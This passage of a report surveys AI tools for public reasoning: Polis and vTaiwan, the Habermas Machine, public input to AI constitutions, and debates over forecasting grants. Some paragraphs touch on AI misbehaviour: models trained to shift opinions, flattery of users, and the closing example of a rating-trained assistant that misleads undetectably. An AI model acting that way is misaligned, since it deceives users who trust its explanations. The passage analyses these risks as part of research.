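All three cases have a large public record, although some of the evidence about COVID-19 is missing. A tracer is much less useful when someone withholds the evidence that matters. In the committee's case, the sellers' pricing records might show whether they had moved costs into delivery charges. If the sellers refuse to release them, the tracer can show that the available evidence stops there, but not what the records contain. To find out, the legislature would have to use its legal power to demand them.

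AI companies already hold evidence of this kind. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. After seeing internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster too.

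A legislator who wanted to know how quickly AI was improving could trace the estimate to METR's report in seconds. She would then reach the redactions and have to decide how far to trust METR's reading of documents she couldn't see. Forethought's sketches include systems that would let a trusted intermediary check confidential information without publishing it. METR played a similar role here, and the public learned more than it would have from Anthropic alone, but a rival expert still could not redo the analysis.

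## AI-assisted deliberation

Suppose forecasts and evidence tracing have convinced every member of a finance committee that automated lenders are leaving small towns for good. Some members want to fine the lenders, some want a public bank, and some think the towns can manage with online loans. They agree on the facts but not on what to do, because they care about different things. Forecasting and fact-checking can identify such a problem, but people still have to agree on a response before they can change the outcome.

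People can try to reach agreement by deliberating, which means explaining their reasons, hearing other people's and sometimes changing their minds. This is hard with large numbers of people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* builds on a trilemma described by the political scientist James Fishkin. A single process can rarely include everyone, count everyone equally and also get people to think carefully. An election includes everyone and counts them equally, but voters needn't discuss anything. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people study a question together, leaves out nearly the whole population. AI tools are meant to ease this trade-off by doing part of a mediator's work.

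### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is an open-source website that Colin Megill and some friends in Seattle created after the protests of 2011. Participants read one another's short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone else's, which limits opportunities for trolling.

The software represents each person as a list of votes. It finds the two directions in which these lists differ most and uses them to place everyone on a flat map, so that people who vote alike appear close together. It then divides the map into opinion groups, without being given any information about which party people support.

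To find statements with support across the groups, Polis uses a score called group-aware consensus, which Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI*. For each group, the software estimates the probability that a random member would agree with the statement, and then it multiplies these probabilities together:

consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2) × …

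Suppose 1,000 people discuss the lenders and fall into groups of 700 and 300. A proposal to ban automated lending wins 95 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small one. A proposal to make lenders give a year's notice before closing a town's last branch wins 70 per cent of the large group and 75 per cent of the small one. The ban gets slightly more votes in total, 725 to 715, but its consensus score is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, while the notice period scores 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.53. This method of bridging is simpler than the Community Notes formula. Because a small group counts as much as a large one, the result depends a good deal on how the software divides people into groups.

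*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that some Polis exercises have involved tens of thousands of people and millions of votes. It also describes early work on using language models to summarise the results. The votes show what people accept but not their reasons for accepting it.

### What Taiwan did with the results

Taiwan was the first country to use Polis nationally. In 2014 protesters occupied government buildings there for more than three weeks over a trade agreement with China. The government then invited activists to build a better way to consult the public, and g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, created vTaiwan, which combined Polis with public meetings.

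Its best-known case, in 2015, was about how to regulate Uber. More than 4,500 people voted on 145 statements, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation*. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes how the voters split into a group that supported Uber and one about twice as large that opposed it. To win more votes, members of each side began writing statements about things that mattered to both, such as passenger safety and insurance. Seven statements won almost universal approval. Audrey Tang, an activist who later became digital minister, took them into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted rules along those lines.

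The dispute still continued. Fortune (2016) reported that in December 2016 the legislature raised the maximum fine for unlicensed ride services from T$150,000 to T$25 million, in a bill aimed at Uber. An editorial in the Taipei Times (2019) still called on the government to bridge the divide between Uber and the taxi industry. The new fines didn't necessarily contradict the consensus, which included a demand that private passenger vehicles be registered. But another of the seven statements called only for "a fair regulatory regime", which both sides could approve while disagreeing about what was fair.

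In 2016, about 450 people used vTaiwan to settle how shops could sell alcohol online without selling it to children, a question that had been deadlocked for years. Within weeks, the government had put their suggestions into a draft bill. Then a new government took office and withdrew every pending bill, and this one never became law.

vTaiwan's website stated in 2018 that 80 per cent of its 26 cases had led to "decisive government action", a phrase vague enough to cover a bill that later died. The Tyee (2020) credited it with the core of around a dozen laws and regulations. That is a good record for a volunteer project, but the government could refuse to discuss a subject there and mostly used it for digital policy. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, argued that the government could have built up vTaiwan's credibility by using it for pension and labour reform. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had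 helped to set it up, called it "a tiger without teeth".

Join, a government-run petition site, has somewhat stronger rules. If a petition gets 5,000 signatures, a participating agency has to answer it point by point. Only 289 of 13,853 proposals had reached that number by June 2022, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung. In one of those, 6,100 people asked for easier access to menstrual cups, and the authorities approved the request.

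### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only find agreement on statements that somebody has written. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes the statements itself. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and published the results in *Science* as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

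The participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another. Each person spent five minutes writing a short opinion, and a language model read all the opinions and drafted 16 possible statements for the group.

A smaller model, trained on the rankings of earlier participants, then predicted how each person would rank the 16 drafts. The system counted these predictions as votes in an election. Suppose five people rank three drafts about the lenders. Two put a public bank first, two put leaving the lenders alone first, and one puts a notice period first. If the other four people put the notice period second, it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, and the system chooses it even though it has the fewest first-place votes. The voting method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote,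 which is useful when one model writes them all.

The system ran this election several times, and the participants ranked the winning drafts themselves. They then criticised the top statement in private, the model wrote revised versions, and they ranked those. In the final choice, they preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly making one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training, and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and nobody has shown that the machine would beat a professional. But it wrote each statement in seconds, whereas people needed several minutes, and a person could not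 combine a thousand opinions.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed. In a group of five, a three-to-two split is a gap of 20 points and a four-to-one split is a gap of 60. The average gap grew by about 8 points, as if one person had joined the majority in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

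Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and opinions within their groups did not converge. So the shift was not just a result of learning what others thought. It may not have required AI, though, since opinions seemed to converge similarly when the human mediator's statement won.

The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one heard no experts and had no period for finding facts, and no public decision depended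 on its conclusions.

### Letting the public write an AI model's rules

Deliberation can also help decide how AI behaves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to ask 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic trains its models with a written list of principles called a constitution. Huang and colleagues compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's, keeping the rest of the training the same.

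Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 275. From these they selected the statements with the highest consensus scores until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution. About half the concepts in the public's version and Anthropic's overlapped. The public's version emphasised objectivity and access for disabled people more. Anthropic published it in full.

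The model trained on it showed less social bias than the company's model in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and was equally good at mathematics and language. People who compared the two models found them about equally helpful and harmless. Some answers differed. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists accept that it happened, while the company's model declined to answer. But the public's model more often refused to give an opinion on political questions, so its answers resembled those of real Americans slightly less, whatever their politics.

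These differences fit the public's principles, but Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether the model followed those principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow any particular principle in their constitutions. The exercise was also easy, since participants mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave.

Anthropic later added one principle from this research, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company had help from "various external experts" in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy on the new constitution it published in January 2026, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

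In 2025, OpenAI ran a similar exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with an AI model's reading of the document about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The company adopted some of the changes that people's answers suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It made these decisions alone and did not ask the participants whether the new wording reflected their views. The participants did not discuss anything with one another, so the exercise was closer to a survey than to deliberation. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI presents such exercises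 as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, but for now the public can only advise on the company's rules.

### From an assembly to a law

The clearest case of a government acting soon after an AI-assisted assembly comes from Taiwan in March 2024. Fraudsters were using deepfakes, realistic fake videos and images made with AI, to advertise false investments. Tang says that the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, then chose 447 people to represent the population. They met online in small groups on a platform built at Stanford University. The AI only facilitated, and participants had to convince the rest of their group before an idea could go further. According to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, their questions included whether large platforms should regulate themselves or face more government supervision.

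Tang says more than 85 per cent of the participants were happy with the final package and the rest could live with it. Legislators debated the package themselves and passed one law in May and another in July. Tang adds, citing official sources, that deepfake investment scams were down by more than 94 per cent in 2025.

This account comes from Tang, who was the minister responsible and had a stake in the assembly's success. In 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs more cautiously called the assembly's views "important references" for policy. Deepfake fraud was unpopular with nearly everyone, so the legislature might have acted against it anyway. The assembly may still have made a difference by showing legislators that people would accept strict rules for platforms. That reassurance could have been valuable because no party had a majority at the time.

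A randomly selected civic assembly on AI in Snohomish County, Washington, found broad support for 35 recommendations. Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the county council formally recognised the assembly's work in July 2026. This commits the council to much less than adopting the recommendations would. AI was the assembly's subject, but may or may not have been used to run it.

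Governments may ignore such results, and a consultation with no consequences can do harm. Kao, the g0v co-founder, warned that vTaiwan could come to look like "openwashing", a pretence of transparency. Governments can reduce this risk by promising in advance to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date, much as Join requires. Legislators would still make the final decision but would have to explain a refusal. The promise is worth less if the government no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes, because voters will have little leverage to demand a better answer.

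### Minority views

A mediator that looks for agreement may leave out people who disagree. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), the paper on the Habermas Machine's forerunner, warned that someone could present a consensus as unanimous when it was not, or use it to justify actions the group never supported.

Tessler and colleagues measured how closely each statement matched the opinions of the majority and the minority. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements. After the round of criticism, that weight rose to 36 per cent. The participants themselves still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Independent raters saw no difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether their statements included the minority's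 view.

Those results come from groups of five. With a thousand people, a system designed to win approval might write something so bland that nobody objects. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* suggests dividing them into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. People could check the result at every stage. But a view held by a hundred of the thousand might have only one supporter at each table. If every table's statement leaves that person's view out, it disappears in the first round. The organisers could prevent this by requiring each table to pass on its main disagreement with its statement. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) offers a way to check for such losses. Its researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions, had AI summarise them, and asked 4,500 other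 people how well a summary represented their view.

In Anthropic's exercise, the researchers accepted no principle with a consensus score below 0.723. The score is the product of the estimated probabilities of agreement in the two opinion groups that Polis found, so every accepted principle had the estimated support of at least 72 per cent of each group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore only partly right to object that the exercise amounted to a kind of majority rule. But a religious or ethnic minority scattered across the two groups could have rejected a principle without affecting its score much.

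### Who frames the question

The people who run a deliberation can influence its result by choosing which statements participants vote on. Anthropic's exercise began with 21 example statements written by the researchers, seven of them based on the company's own principles. The researchers also removed proposals they considered irrelevant, including one that AI should report illegal activity, which the model could not do. They had reasonable grounds and published their data, but participants could not vote on that proposal.

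An AI mediator can also influence participants, because it chooses the words they respond to. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups in their assembly moved in the direction that the machine's statements leaned, and found no clear link. This is reassuring about a system whose makers wanted it to be fair, but it is little evidence about one whose owner wants a particular outcome. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that developers can train a model to shift opinions. A legislature could protect itself by having two mediators from different suppliers work on the same opinions, and by letting participants write their own statements to compete with the machine's.

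Participants may also try to manipulate the mediator, for example by exaggerating their views to pull the statement towards their position. The Habermas Machine limits this somewhat by using rankings, which don't record how strongly anyone feels. But people who use it repeatedly might still learn what kind of opinion shifts the statement in their favour.

The machine also keeps participants apart, which protects shy people from pressure but takes away opponents' chance to build trust with each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Two parties that accept the same paragraph without meeting may be less willing to stand by it when that requires sacrifices. A human mediator could avoid some of these problems by using the machine to draft statements and then discussing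 them with everyone in the room.

### Agreement and understanding

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often said that they had learned about the issue, but nobody tested whether they had. People are not always good judges of this. For example, the Turkish students who practised mathematics with a chatbot thought they had learned more than they had.

Agreement is a poor measure of understanding. Suppose all five people in a group wrongly believe that a subsidy lowered food prices by 4 per cent. The AI mediator would write a statement that the subsidy works, everyone would endorse it, and the group would look like a success. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the mediator does not check facts and that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. A legislature could give participants a map of the evidence before they write anything, and test their knowledge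 before and after the deliberation. If it also ran some groups without the mediator, it could see whether mediation made people better informed or only more likely to agree.

People can also understand one another better without learning anything new about the issue. A Polis map shows participants which of their views others share, and the Taiwanese groups seem to have used it to find out what their opponents would accept. That kind of knowledge can be enough to make people act. The loan officers, for example, would strike if they knew how many of their colleagues were willing to join.

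## How funders and research groups took up the idea

Charitable funders were paying for forecasting research years before anyone presented it as a defence against gradual loss of control. In 2025 several groups began to support a wider range of AI tools for reasoning. Early in 2026 the largest of these funders closed its forecasting programme, and people argued publicly about whether the money had achieved anything.

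### Forecasting grants before 2025

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has supported forecasting since 2015. In February 2024 it started a dedicated forecasting programme with two staff. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Benjamin Tereick (2024) wrote that he wanted more decision-makers to use forecasts, and more forecasts on questions that could change their decisions. He did not yet know which kinds of project were most promising.

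Open Philanthropy's web page *Forecasting* argues that politicians, officials and managers often rely on vague impressions of the future to make decisions that affect millions of people. After a war or a pandemic, it is then hard to tell whether they could have foreseen it, or whom to trust next time. Forecasts expressed as probabilities leave a record that people can check. By November 2025 the forecasting programme listed 31 grants worth more than $44 million.

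Many readers doubted that this was a good use of charitable money. One commenter on the forum version, *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, wrote that forecasting attracts curious people who like games, and that nobody had yet made a robust case for funding it. Another pointed out that researchers had known how to find good forecasters since at least 2012, and that the unsolved problem was turning forecasts into results. The largest earlier grants had gone to platforms and research: $8.5 million to Metaculus, $8.0 million to a University of Maryland laboratory to develop two forecasting platforms, and $6.3 million to the Forecasting Research Institute.

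Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought most of these grants were worth much less than Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety. He ranked AI products for forecasting and reasoning near the top of his list of possible new projects. But he worried that even good products wouldn't convince people of the truth, because beliefs often depend on status and social circles.

Tereick replied that forecasting had accounted for only about 1 per cent of Open Philanthropy's spending. He agreed that forecasts based on human judgement had been less successful than people might have expected ten years earlier. He thought that if the programme looked like a success in five to ten years, it would be largely because its staff had worked hard to make forecasts useful for decisions.

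### A fellowship and a career profile

FLF's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025. FLF offered each fellow $25,000 to $50,000 to work on a pilot tool, along with a shared office near San Francisco and a chance to present the result to possible funders.

FLF feared that fast changes would disorient leaders, who would then misunderstand their situation or fail to coordinate, and so steer the world into "gradual or acute catastrophe". It hoped that good enough tools would help people avoid a world in which humans are "increasingly irrelevant", which is close to the fear of gradual disempowerment. But FLF expected the tools to be useful whether AI arrived slowly or suddenly, so its case for the fellowship did not depend on the gradual scenario.

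Several of the fellows' projects continued afterwards, some with FLF's support, according to a reply on Forethought's newsletter. FLF was unsure whether to run another fellowship.

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggested that a few hundred people should work in the field. The profile draws heavily on Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, but it is less optimistic than Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt about many more people working in the field. 80,000 Hours rated the field "sometimes recommended" and told readers they might do more good on one of its top-priority problems.

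80,000 Hours recommended the work mainly because AI might compress a century of progress into a decade, which would leave governments months for decisions that used to take years. To show that useful technology can arrive late, it gives the example of mRNA vaccines, which relied on methods that scientists had proven by the mid-2000s but did not reach the public until late 2020. The example is weaker than it looks, because nobody could have designed a COVID-19 vaccine before the virus appeared. A tool that people already needed and could have built years earlier would be better evidence.

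80,000 Hours also warns that forecasting work could make AI systems better at planning, an ability that might help them disempower people. It considers fact-checking much safer to work on. It expects tools for better decisions to do more good than harm, because it thinks few people are malicious and most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or a failure to cooperate. This explanation is more plausible for a war that nobody wanted than for automated lending, which some members of the finance committee may support because their districts profit from it.

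### The call for proposals and the closure

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving announced in its newsletter that it had opened a call for projects using AI to improve forecasting and decision-making. According to its *Request for Proposals*, it planned to spend about $8–10 million and expected typical grants to be between $100,000 and $1 million, for projects lasting six months to two years.

Coefficient Giving wanted forecasts to be relevant as well as accurate. It pointed out that a candidate's chance of winning an election can rise from 45 to 60 per cent without giving most people a reason to act differently. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax would be more useful to a legislator. The call also invited software that breaks a vague question into parts forecasters can answer, and explanations that help officials decide whether to rely on a forecast.

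The other half of the call, on sound reasoning, covered fact-checkers, tools that trace claims to their sources, and tests of AI models. Some tests would measure whether people were better informed after using a model, much as Finnveden had proposed in 2024. Others would check whether a model flatters its users or changes its answer when someone rewords the question.

Coefficient Giving expected AI companies to correct obvious errors without help, since lawyers won't keep paying for an assistant that invents court cases. It thought companies had less reason to correct subtle errors that don't drive customers away. Competition can even make mild flattery worse, because users may like it. If researchers published regular scores for such faults, companies might compete to reduce them. This argument for extra work is more specific than the general claim that charities can speed up useful tools,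 because it identifies faults that the market may not fix.

Coefficient Giving was more confident about forecasting than about reasoning tools, and expected to fund more forecasting projects. It thought leading models might match superforecasters before 2030, but several AI systems had roughly done so by July 2026, so money spent only on improving accuracy would probably have sped this up very little. Making forecasts usable and testing models for subtle errors were neglected, and its funding call covered both.

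Coefficient Giving had also considered whether its grants might speed up dangerous AI. It judged them more likely to help than harm, partly because the sums were modest and partly because they would pay for particular uses of AI rather than more powerful models.

The call closed on 7 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the programme, by then called the Forecasting Fund, and expected to support fewer of the proposed projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as its Navigating Transformative AI fund.

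Neither notice gave a reason for the closure, so it was not a public judgement that the work had failed. The programme closed about two years after it began, well short of the five to ten years Tereick had mentioned. Applicants now have to compete with other projects on AI risk. This may favour forecasts with an obvious use, and a general tool for legislators will probably be harder to fund than a forecast of AI progress.

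### Had the money achieved anything?

Soon after the fund closed, Marcus Abramovitch (2026) called for an end to the remaining grants in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction site, for about a year. His post was aimed at effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. He thought the movement's funders had spent close to $100 million on forecasting.

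Abramovitch compared forecasting to cryptocurrency because enthusiasts of both go looking for problems to solve with their tool. He argued that after so much spending, forecasting's supporters should be able to name important decisions that forecasts had clearly improved. Other charities can point to families who are no longer poor, or to hens no longer kept in cages. He also thought that if forecasts were valuable, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions, but much of it had gone to platforms and software.

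He thought the funding had continued because forecasting is fun and has become part of the movement's culture. Someone who moves a market on an AI question from 57 to 53 per cent can feel they have improved the world's understanding, when they have mainly played a game.

Readers disputed some of Abramovitch's figures. He had written that the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts for organisations, had received millions in grants. A representative of the centre replied that it had not, and that most of its income came from clients. Another reader guessed that funders concerned with AI and the long-term future spent perhaps $10 million a year on forecasting, even counting projects such as *AI 2027*. That seems low for 2025, when Coefficient Giving's fund alone granted $15.9 million, according to a figure posted in the same discussion.

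Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, agreed with many of the criticisms. He wrote that the impact of forecasting research had fallen far short of what he had long dreamed of, but he argued that much of its influence was confidential. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable models and advised senior US national security officials, but could not publish most of the details.

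Rosenberg's clearest public example begins with a tournament on existential risk that the institute ran in 2022. Participants' forecasts implied that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests of its abilities, and showed that progress on those tests would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. Researchers therefore needed better tests, and Rosenberg had heard from people involved that this helped prompt a call for proposals from Coefficient Giving.

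In this case a forecast does seem to have influenced a decision. But Coefficient Giving was also one of the institute's main funders, and its *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* records that it had awarded the institute $75,000 for its report on the tournament. A funder that already believes in forecasting is easily persuaded by a forecast, so it would be more convincing if a ministry changed its plans after reading one it had not paid for.

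Forecasts can also influence decisions for the worse. Rosenberg conceded that superforecasters and typical experts often underestimate progress in AI. If an AI company relaxed its precautions because of such an underestimate, its decision would be worse, but the forecasters could still count it as evidence of impact. One participant in the discussion suspected that helping AI companies did more harm than good, but didn't know enough about the work to be sure.

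Rosenberg wanted people to compare forecasting with think tanks and organisations that publish data, such as Our World in Data, because their effects are also spread out and hard to measure. This is fairer than comparing it with malaria nets. Forecasters would still need to show that a dollar does more when spent on their work than on a good think tank, and Rosenberg was disappointed by most attempts to measure the impact of either kind of work.

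A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, thought the enthusiasm for forecasting was greater than the evidence justified, but that it was too early to call the work a failure. They doubted that further gains in precision were worth funding, because no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65 per cent than on one of 63.

The finance committee might have to decide whether to spend $10 million this year to keep enough bank staff trained to assess loans. If the automated lenders withdrew, the country would lose $50 million without them, so the training is worth its cost if the chance of a withdrawal is above 20 per cent. A forecast that moved the committee's estimate from 63 to 65 per cent would not change its decision. One that correctly moved it from 10 to 30 per cent would lead the committee to buy the training, preventing an expected loss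 of $15 million for $10 million.

The Founders Pledge reader had also investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed saw good forecasts as a side effect and cared more about the work that produced them, such as finding useful questions, bringing disagreements into the open and explaining the reasons for a judgement. If they are right, an AI system that supplies only a probability would leave out the most useful part.

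Abramovitch also posted his argument on LessWrong. Lifland replied that he mostly agreed about forecasts that combine many people's quick estimates, and was more excited by deep studies that offer new ways of thinking about AI. Another reader argued that prediction markets had improved public debate. In 2016, prominent news outlets gave Hillary Clinton about a 99 per cent chance of becoming president. The reader thought outlets now published more reasonable figures, largely because they could quote the markets. That would improve collective understanding, but the reader offered only an impression of the change and its cause.

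The dispute bears on whether people would act on better understanding. After ten years of grants, there is little public evidence that forecasts have changed important decisions outside the small field of AI safety. This counts only slightly against the premise that they would, because confidentiality hides some of the evidence and most grants paid people to make forecasts rather than to help institutions use them. The Swift Centre's representative made much the same complaint. Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies, wrote that she was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. Her trial could test the premise much more directly than another contest over forecasting accuracy.

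### Later in 2026

Ozzie Gooen started the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute in 2019. It built free software for estimating uncertain quantities, mainly for researchers trying to do good. In 2026 Gooen left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind and put the institute into maintenance mode, so it keeps its main software running but does no new research. It has no full-time staff and enough money for at least four years of basic upkeep.

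Gooen said he had felt short of computing power, had become more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon, and expected to do more good in the new job. Raising money had also been difficult, though the institute usually asked for much less than $1 million a year. Two funders interested in such work, the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, had both closed fairly quickly. Gooen had been almost the institute's only worker for the previous year, so his change of job shows how few people the field relied on, though it is little evidence about the value of the tools.

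By August 2026, EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants, had announced a Transformative AI Fund. It replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million since 2017. *Closing the LTFF* explains that few other funders supported AI safety when the old fund began, but several now run large programmes. The new fund started with about $1 million and hopes to raise much more. It focuses on technical safety and AI governance, and lists forecasting among the supporting fields.

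EA Funds expects money to become much less scarce. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to the amount people intend to give away. Organisations able to use the money would then be scarce, and they take time to build. If EA Funds is right, a first grant of $25,000 in 2026 could matter more than a much larger one three years later. But new donors may be no more interested in tools for public understanding than existing ones are.

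FLF continued to spend on such tools. In October, when it announced the prizes for its competition on mapping evidence, it said it was "still investing in this space". It had told entrants in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (2026) that a $50,000 winner would have about a 75 per cent chance of being offered further paid work. FLF also hoped to use the resulting tools to decide how to spend its own money. This would give the developers at least one real user, though one far more receptive than a divided legislature would be.

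Some grants are much smaller. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* introduces 24 people who received between $1,000 and $10,000 each from the institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group. Grants of that size can pay for a prototype, but not for the years of testing and upkeep a public institution would need before relying on a tool.

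These sums are small compared with funding for technical safety research. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical safety projects with about $40 million to spend over five months. That is four to five times what it later planned to spend on AI forecasting and sound reasoning combined. Across all causes, Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025.

The two kinds of work overlap, however. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) describes a $300,000 grant to study motivated reasoning (reasoning bent towards a preferred conclusion) in language models. The money came from a programme on trustworthy AI, but the project could also have suited Coefficient Giving's call. Counting only grants labelled "forecasting" or "reasoning" therefore misses some of the spending on the problem.

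### The reasons they gave

| Programme | Size | Main reason given | Other reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme, from 2024 | Over $44 million by November 2025 | High-stakes decisions in general | Catastrophic risks, including those from AI and biotechnology |
| FLF's fellowship, 2025 | $25,000–50,000 per fellow | High-stakes decisions about AI | Gradual loss of control; sudden catastrophe |
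| 80,000 Hours' profile, 2025 | A few hundred people | High-stakes decisions about AI | AI systems with their own goals; conflict; misinformation |
| Coefficient Giving's call, 2025–26 | $8–10 million planned | High-stakes decisions in general | Catastrophic mistakes about AI; misleading AI answers |
| EA Funds' new fund, 2026 | About $1 million to start | Catastrophic risks from AI | Other effects of AI on the long-term future |
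| FLF's competition, 2026 | Over $200,000 | Unreliable information on disputed questions | Better decisions about FLF's own spending |
| Cosmos Institute's truth-seeking grants | $1,000–10,000 each | Open inquiry and independent thought | None |

The usual argument for the programmes is that powerful people will have to make difficult decisions and could make terrible mistakes. None of the programmes gives AI takeover as its main reason. Only FLF's fellowship clearly gives gradual loss of control as a reason, and it also cites sudden catastrophe.

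Open Philanthropy was funding forecasting four years before Christiano published *What failure looks like*, so the failure stories did not start the spending. It funded forecasting largely because of Tetlock's research and the poor record of vague predictions. The stories may have had more influence on what funders added in 2025. FLF advertised its fellowship within months of *Gradual Disempowerment*'s publication and used similar language.

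The people who developed the safety argument were close to the funders. Finnveden gave substantial input to Coefficient Giving's call. The call also thanks Cotton-Barratt, Greenblatt and Turan, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Critch has served on the board of Gooen's institute. So the funders very probably knew the argument, and they may have left some of their reasons out of pages written for a wide range of applicants.

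The reasons that funders and research groups published are closest to Finnveden's argument about unforced errors. Coefficient Giving expected decision-makers to face unfamiliar choices about AI under time pressure and make potentially catastrophic mistakes. It also drew on the point in Christiano's 2019 essay that developers improve AI most easily on tasks they can measure, but only to predict which tools companies would neglect. The failure stories seem to have added one more reason for supporting these tools to several older ones.

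A funder's reason for backing these tools affects who gets them. Coefficient Giving mainly had in mind lawmakers, senior officials, company executives and scientists working on dangerous technologies. Better advice for a few thousand such people might prevent an avoidable mistake. It would do less to prevent a gradual loss of control if some of them profit at every step and the voters who might object have no evidence trusted by all sides.

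## Can the tools be trusted? The debate of 2026

A tool can give voters and legislators shared evidence only if they trust it, and the evidence helps them only if the tool deserves that trust. Most early writing on AI for epistemics was about getting such tools built. In April 2026, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considered what happens when building them becomes easy. Two years earlier, AI models had been too weak for most of these tools. By 2026, Forethought believed that existing models were good enough for many of them, and that the tools were missing mainly because nobody had done the work of building them. AI can increasingly do that work, so anyone with enough computing power may soon be able to produce a strong tool quickly.

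Forethought expects other obstacles to limit the tools. Computing power costs money, so AI companies and governments may build better tools than charities can. People also have to adopt a tool before it can help them. And developers need *ground truth*, a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. AI became good at programming partly because developers can test whether a program works. No similar test shows whether an explanation of an economy is right. Developers can ask people to judge, but their judgments make up a growing share of the cost as AI takes over the rest of the work.

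### How a tool could mislead its users

*Epistemic misalignment* means that a tool steers its users away from the truth in ways they cannot detect, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose a company uses its customers' ratings to train an assistant that explains economic policy. On each of 100 questions, the assistant can give a sound explanation or a misleading one, and customers prefer whichever is clearer. The sound explanation is clearer on 70 questions and the misleading one on 30. Before training, the assistant picks at random and gives the sound explanation about 50 times. After training, it always picks the clearer explanation, so it gives the sound one 70 times. Customers are better informed overall, but on 30 questions the assistant now misleads them every time instead of half the time. The company can't detect this from the ratings, because customers prefer the misleading explanations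 on those questions.

A training method that produced only weak tools would do little harm, since few people would rely on them. Forethought worries more about methods that produce strong tools optimised for slightly the wrong goal, much as Christiano worried about proxies.

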